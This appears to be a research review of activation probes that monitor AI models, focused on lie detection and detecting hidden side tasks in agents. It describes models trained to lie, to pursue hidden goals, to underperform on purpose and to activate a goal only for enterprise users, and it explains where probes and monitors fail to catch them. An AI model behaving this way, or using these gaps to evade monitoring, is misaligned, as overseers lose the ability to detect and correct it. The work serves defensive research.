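To test whether a probe reads too few activations, a researcher can keep the moment of reading fixed and add more layers, earlier tokens or the key-value cache. *Before the Last Token* found that probes on the final prompt token missed many jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, even though earlier tokens could contain evidence readable by a probe. If a wider probe succeeds at the same moment, either the original probe read too few activations or the additional ones gave the wider probe more clues from the prompt.

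Comparing runs that start from the same prompt but end differently removes the clues that come from the prompt. A probe that responds only to the prompt then scores exactly 0.5. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for two open models that each attempted 500 programming tasks ten times. Early in a run, probes on hidden states averaged only 0.513 and 0.509 at separating successes from failures on the same task. The same method scored 1.000 on a feature that encoded the outcome, so it could detect a signal when one was present. On another set of programming runs, a predictor given only each model's failure rate on each task scored 0.945 across tasks and 0.500 within them.

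On those other runs, predictors that used the agent's visible behaviour improved from an AUROC of 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten, which suggests that the outcome is partly determined during the run. *Goal-Drift Probes* reports a much higher AUROC, 0.989 three steps before failure, for an agent in a simulated household. The signal carried over to new types of task and remained after information about the step number was removed. These results make task difficulty a less likely explanation, but only comparing runs of the same task would rule it out.

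This control can't work before the first output token, because all runs of a prompt share the same activations up to that point. The best substitute is a classifier that reads only the prompt. In *probing for calibrated rare action*, a post on LessWrong, such a classifier reached an AUROC of 0.90, while the activation probe reached 0.83 on email tasks. Researchers also need to check what their labels record. The probe in *The Probe Detected the Banner, Not the Attack* had an AUROC of 0.998, but its labels recorded only whether the screen showed an overlay used for attacks, not whether the agent had recognised a malicious instruction.

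### How much an early warning is worth

An alternative to early prediction is to check the action after the model has written it but before the software carries it out. In Sinha's experiment, a rule that looked only at which tool the model had called caught every unsafe call at that stage. This result was guaranteed because Sinha had defined unsafe calls by the tool. An early probe would be more valuable where the harm isn't obvious from the call, as with an ordinary email that has a damaging attachment.

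How accurate a monitor must be also depends on what happens when it raises an alarm. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues estimated that, on one dataset, stopping doomed runs to save computing would be worthwhile only with a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 to 0.93, while early monitors reached 0.50 to 0.55. A safety monitor that pauses the agent for a closer check could tolerate more false alarms than one that ends the run.

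## Lie detectors that read many layers and tokens

One way to improve a probe that misses something is to let it read more layers and tokens. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) tested this for lie detection. It compared narrow and wide probes, trained on the same data, on nine models, the largest of which were Qwen3.5-397B, Nemotron-3 Ultra and Kimi K3. Using wide probes helped a great deal on Kimi K3 and much less consistently on the other models.

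Hollinsworth and colleagues count a statement as a lie if the model believes it is false, whatever its intention, so a researcher has to know what the model believes to label one. In the training data, nearly every lie contradicts something earlier in the text or a well-known fact, so a researcher can label it from the transcript. They kept the harder cases for testing, such as a model's denial that it has a secret goal, which can be a lie from one model and true from another.

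### Training on questions about earlier answers

The training set has 163,016 transcripts, and half of them end in a lie. About three quarters come from existing datasets with a follow-up question added. In these, the assistant gives a true or false answer, the user asks "Did you answer accurately?", and the assistant replies yes or no. The label applies to this last reply, so "Yes" is a lie after a false answer and "No" is a lie after a true one.

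As in the locked-door example, a linear probe can detect the mismatch only if the model has already compared the two answers. If the four combinations were equally common and a linear probe picked up only the two separate facts, it would be at chance on these transcripts, and its AUROC could not exceed about 0.71 even if it were perfect on all the others. The linear probes on Qwen3.5-397B averaged 0.925 on held-out transcripts, so the model must do much of the comparing itself.

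Another 18% of the transcripts come from families in which models lied under instructions, under pressure, or while playing deception games. The rest cover special cases, such as an assistant that misreports a tool's output. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong. Only 5.5% of the transcripts contain written reasoning, and models other than the ones under test wrote nearly all of them.

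### Asking the model whether it lied

In testing, the researchers also added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" after the suspected lie and filled in the answer "Yes." for the model. As the model processes this answer, attention can bring in information from the whole conversation. If the model computes whether "Yes." is true, even a probe that reads only the last token may detect the result.

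They repeated this with "No." and subtracted one probe score from the other:

$$c = s(\text{Yes.}) - s(\text{No.})$$

Subtracting one score from the other cancels out anything that raises both equally, such as a suspicious topic. The order of subtraction is reversed for questions where "No." would be the lie.

The wording of the question mattered most in small models. In tests of agents, rewording it changed a probe's AUROC by up to 0.33 in Qwen3.5-2B, but by at most 0.06 in the Qwen3.5 models with 9 billion parameters or more.

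### Two narrow probes and two wide ones

All four probes read the same six layers, spread from 30% to 90% of the model's depth. The two narrow probes read only the last token of the answer, score each layer separately, and average the six scores. One is linear, and the other applies a small neural network with 256 hidden units to each of the six layers.

The two wide probes read every token of the final user and assistant turns and combine the layers before giving a score. The covariance probe joins the six vectors at each token, compresses them to 64 numbers, and computes the mean and covariance of those numbers over the tokens, ignoring token order. The covariance can reveal information that an average hides. In the locked-door example, the variance of the two bits is ¼ when they differ and 0 when they match, so the variance detects the contradiction that every weighted sum missed.

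The other wide probe is a small transformer, which Hollinsworth and colleagues call axial because it applies attention along one axis of the grid at a time. In each of its four blocks, every token first attends to earlier tokens at the same layer, and then the six layers at each token attend to one another.

Even the wide probes read fairly little. Once the researchers append a question, the final turns consist of that question and its one-word answer, so the probes read six layers at perhaps a dozen tokens and do not read the suspected lie itself.

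### Separating span, capacity and data

The main test used 14 scenarios from SHADE-Arena, in which an agent does an ordinary task with software tools. In half of the runs, its system prompt also told it to complete a hidden side task. After each step, the researchers appended the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" The probes had to classify each step by whether the agent had started the side task.

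The four AUROCs were within 0.05 of one another on most of the larger models, with Kimi K3 the exception. The table also gives the share of side-task steps that each probe caught when its threshold flagged 1% of the other steps.

| Probe | Weights on Kimi K3 | AUROC, Kimi K3 | Steps caught, Kimi K3 | Steps caught, Nemotron-3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, linear | 43,000 | 0.89 | 16.4% | 45.6% |
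| Narrow, neural network | 11.0 million | 0.94 | 30.5% | 39.2% |
| Wide, covariance | 5.5 million | 0.98 | 64.5% | 29.1% |
| Wide, axial | 8.1 million | 0.98 | 61.2% | 29.9% |

The probes differed much more at this threshold than in AUROC, and the wide ones didn't always do better. On Nemotron-3 Ultra, the simplest probe caught the most. The wide probes' advantage on Kimi K3 is probably real, because it also appeared in BashArena, a set of system-administration tasks. The wide probes scored 0.97 to 0.99 there with each of three questions, and the narrow ones scored 0.73 to 0.85.

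Some of this difference could come from capacity, the number of weights a probe can adjust. The two narrow probes have the same span, so comparing them isolates the effect of capacity. The one with more weights had an AUROC 0.05 higher on Kimi K3. The covariance probe has half as many weights as the narrow neural network but scored 0.04 higher, which suggests that span matters too. However, Hollinsworth and colleagues chose the training settings on Qwen3.5-397B, and those settings worked poorly for the narrow network on Kimi K3. Its AUROC on held-out training data was 0.917, compared with 0.946 for the best settings they tried. Better tuning might have closed part of its gap with the covariance probe.

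Increasing the data from 39,000 to 153,000 transcripts raised the AUROC by 0.01 or less in ten of twelve combinations of probe and model. The largest gain was 0.175, for the same narrow network on Kimi K3, which is another sign that this probe was hard to train. At 39,000 transcripts, using all 28 families of examples instead of 14 made almost no difference.

The wide probes' thresholds also carried over better to new kinds of lie. In one test, models developed in China answered politically sensitive questions, sometimes falsely. All four probes had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on Kimi K3. But at thresholds meant to flag 5% of honest training transcripts, both wide probes flagged every false answer, while the narrow network flagged 43% and the linear probe 17%. None of the probes flagged an honest answer.

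The best probes in the agent tests mostly did better than language models that read the agent's actions as text. On Qwen3.5-397B, the covariance probe caught 73% of side-task steps in SHADE-Arena at the 1% threshold, at least 25 percentage points more than Kimi K3 as a text monitor. But on Kimi K3's own runs, GPT-6.1 Sol caught 65.1%, slightly more than the best probe.

The text monitors did not receive the system prompt that assigned the side task, but the agent's activations depended on it. A probe could have exploited this by detecting only the instruction. Such a probe would also have flagged steps before the side task began, which count as harmless, so its AUROC on Qwen3.5-397B would have been about 0.83. The best probe reached 0.987 in SHADE-Arena, so it must also have detected what the agent had done.

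False alarms would still be a problem in use. Honest runs of Qwen3.5-397B averaged about 31 steps. If each harmless step had an independent 1% chance of triggering an alarm, about 27% of those runs would include at least one false alarm.

### More layers or more tokens?

The wide probes read more tokens and also add a way of combining layers, so the experiment can't show which change matters more. Other studies make one change at a time.

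In *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection*, Suresh, Al Jundi and colleagues (2025) applied attention across the layers at a single token. Their probe did better than probes on individual layers for five models and three tasks. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues varied how many layers their linear probe reads. When it read all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4, about 1.4% of attacks in a test set succeeded, and reading fewer layers consistently gave worse results. A probe therefore doesn't have to be complicated to benefit from more layers, although each extra layer also adds weights. Using more than about a quarter of the training data did not help, unlike in the lie-detection study.

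In *Beyond Token Probes*, Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues (2025) read activations across all layers and tokens because the best position to probe for wrong answers differed between models. On questions about films, the position that worked best in Mistral 7B scored about 7 AUROC points lower in each of two other models than that model's own best position. Their detector, ACT-ViT, treats the layers and tokens of a response like the rows and columns of an image. It shrinks this grid by taking maxima over neighbouring cells, then classifies the result with a Vision Transformer, a network designed for images. ACT-ViT consistently did better than single-position probes across 15 combinations of model and dataset. It also transferred to a new model when the researchers retrained only the layer that converts that model's activations into a shared format.

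A detector may not need the full set of activations, though. In *ActMap* (2026), the input to ACT-ViT covers 8 layers by 100 tokens and takes up 6.25 MiB per response. Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026) discarded token order in *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition*. For each unit in nine middle layers, they recorded the maximum and the high and low values over the response, along with changes between layers, and compressed all this to 896 numbers. Their detector had a higher AUROC than ACT-ViT in six of eight settings, and keeping rough token order never added more than 0.37 points.

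The extra layers also seem to have added little. On one dataset, Sharma and colleagues got an average AUROC of 86.8% from the maxima at one middle layer, compared with 87.9% for the full detector. The answers were at most 64 tokens long, so a maximum was unlikely to pick up much irrelevant text.

### Models with hidden goals

*Telling FIBS* also revisits a negative result from the UK AI Security Institute. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) argues that many tests of lie detectors use models that may not be lying. A model trained to claim that the sky is green might have come to believe it, or might just be repeating the words.

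They therefore trained 13 models to have seven kinds of hidden behaviour, and kept only lies where the written reasoning stated the true belief. They also looked for signs of the belief in new tasks. One model, trained to assume that the user is a woman, used feminine forms when translating the user's sentence into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked directly.

Cooney and colleagues' best probe read one layer at the yes-or-no answer to a question like "did you lie in the last message?" Its AUROC was 0.87 on lies that models were prompted to tell, but 0.75 on the fine-tuned models. Its balanced accuracy (the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared) fell from 0.81 to 0.65. When a prompt rather than fine-tuning produced the gender behaviour, the AUROC was 0.90 to 0.93, so the fine-tuning is a likely cause of the drop. They suggested that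 probes on several layers might work better.

Hollinsworth and colleagues tried this with the axial probe on seven of the same models, without appending a question, and got a median AUROC of 0.94. Their single-layer linear probes, trained on the new data, had medians of 0.74 to 0.86 at the four deeper layers. The wider and more flexible probe therefore explains at least 0.09 of the 0.19 improvement. Differences in the training data and test questions may explain the rest. The text also still included the models' written reasoning, which mentions the hidden goal, so the probes could have detected that the answer contradicted the reasoning. Detecting such a contradiction is much closer to what they had learned from the training data.

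When the researchers removed the reasoning and appended "Did you respond truthfully?", the advantage of wide reading almost disappeared. Median AUROCs were 0.89 and 0.90 for the narrow probes and 0.90 and 0.91 for the wide ones. This would be expected if the question causes the model to gather the relevant information at the last token. The comparison with the earlier setup isn't clean, however, because the narrow probes now averaged six layers and the honest answers were also different.

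The table compares the axial probe with two alternatives under these conditions. One is the model's own reply, scored by how much more likely the model is to admit lying than to deny it. The other is an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations copied into it. The last column gives the axial probe's AUROC when the conversation began with an example of the hidden behaviour.

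| What the model hides | Axial probe | Model's own reply | Activation oracle | Axial probe after an example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steers users away from harming animals | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Praises Anthropic researchers uncritically | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Invents citations on AI safety | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Promotes itself over other assistants | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
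| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Assumes the user is a man | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Gets English maths questions wrong on purpose | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Promotes a cloud company to enterprise users | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The model's own reply does as well as the probe at the median, so the appended question may matter more here than the choice of probe. For the two gender models, the reply does much better, so the final vector that produces it must have contained a usable signal that the probe missed. This could be because the probe stops at 90% of the model's depth or because it was trained on other kinds of lie.

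None of these methods is reliable enough to rule out that a model is lying. At a threshold that flagged 2% of honest answers, the axial probe detected a median of 40% of lies. Neither study included models trained to evade the probes, and such training can defeat activation monitors.

### Goals that are inactive when the probe reads

The cloud-company model shows a limit that reading more layers and tokens can't remove. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained it to recommend Bird Labs, a fictional provider of computing power, and to deny having this goal, but only when the system prompt marks the user as an enterprise customer. They trained it to behave like the original model for free users. In validation, it recommended Bird Labs in 158 of 159 answers to enterprise users about computing hardware, and in none of 159 answers to free users.

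For enterprise users, the axial probe caught 94% of the false denials while flagging 2% of honest answers, with an AUROC of 0.997. For free users, it caught 2% of the same kind of denial, no more than its false positive rate, with an AUROC of 0.745.

As a lie detector, the probe may be right in both cases. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model, in its role for free users, believes it has no hidden goal. For an auditor, the free-user result is still a miss, because the same weights will promote Bird Labs as soon as one line of the system prompt changes. A monitor reads what the model computes for one text. If the model doesn't use the goal when processing that text, there may be no trace of it at any layer or token.

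The model that fails English maths questions on purpose is a less clear case. The axial probe had an AUROC of 0.63 on its denials and caught 5% of them at the 2% threshold. The activation oracle read all 64 layers at every token of the same input and caught only 18 of 282. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not believe it has the goal when it denies it. When they had it answer a maths question first, the probe's AUROC rose to 0.93.

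An inactive belief would explain this rise, but the training data could also explain it more simply. That data consists mostly of statements that contradict something in the conversation, as the model's denial does after it has given a deliberately wrong answer. The belief also can't have been entirely inactive in the comparison with Cooney and colleagues, because the reasoning about underperforming was still in the text, yet the axial probe scored only 0.70. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the score may be low because this model reasons that it is "trained to" underperform instead of stating that it does. Varying this wording while keeping the behaviour the same could help separate these explanations.

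Showing the model an example first raised the AUROC for all eight models, so it may be a useful addition to an audit. But the researchers knew each hidden goal and chose the opening task to match it. An auditor who doesn't know the goal would have to try many tasks and many kinds of user.
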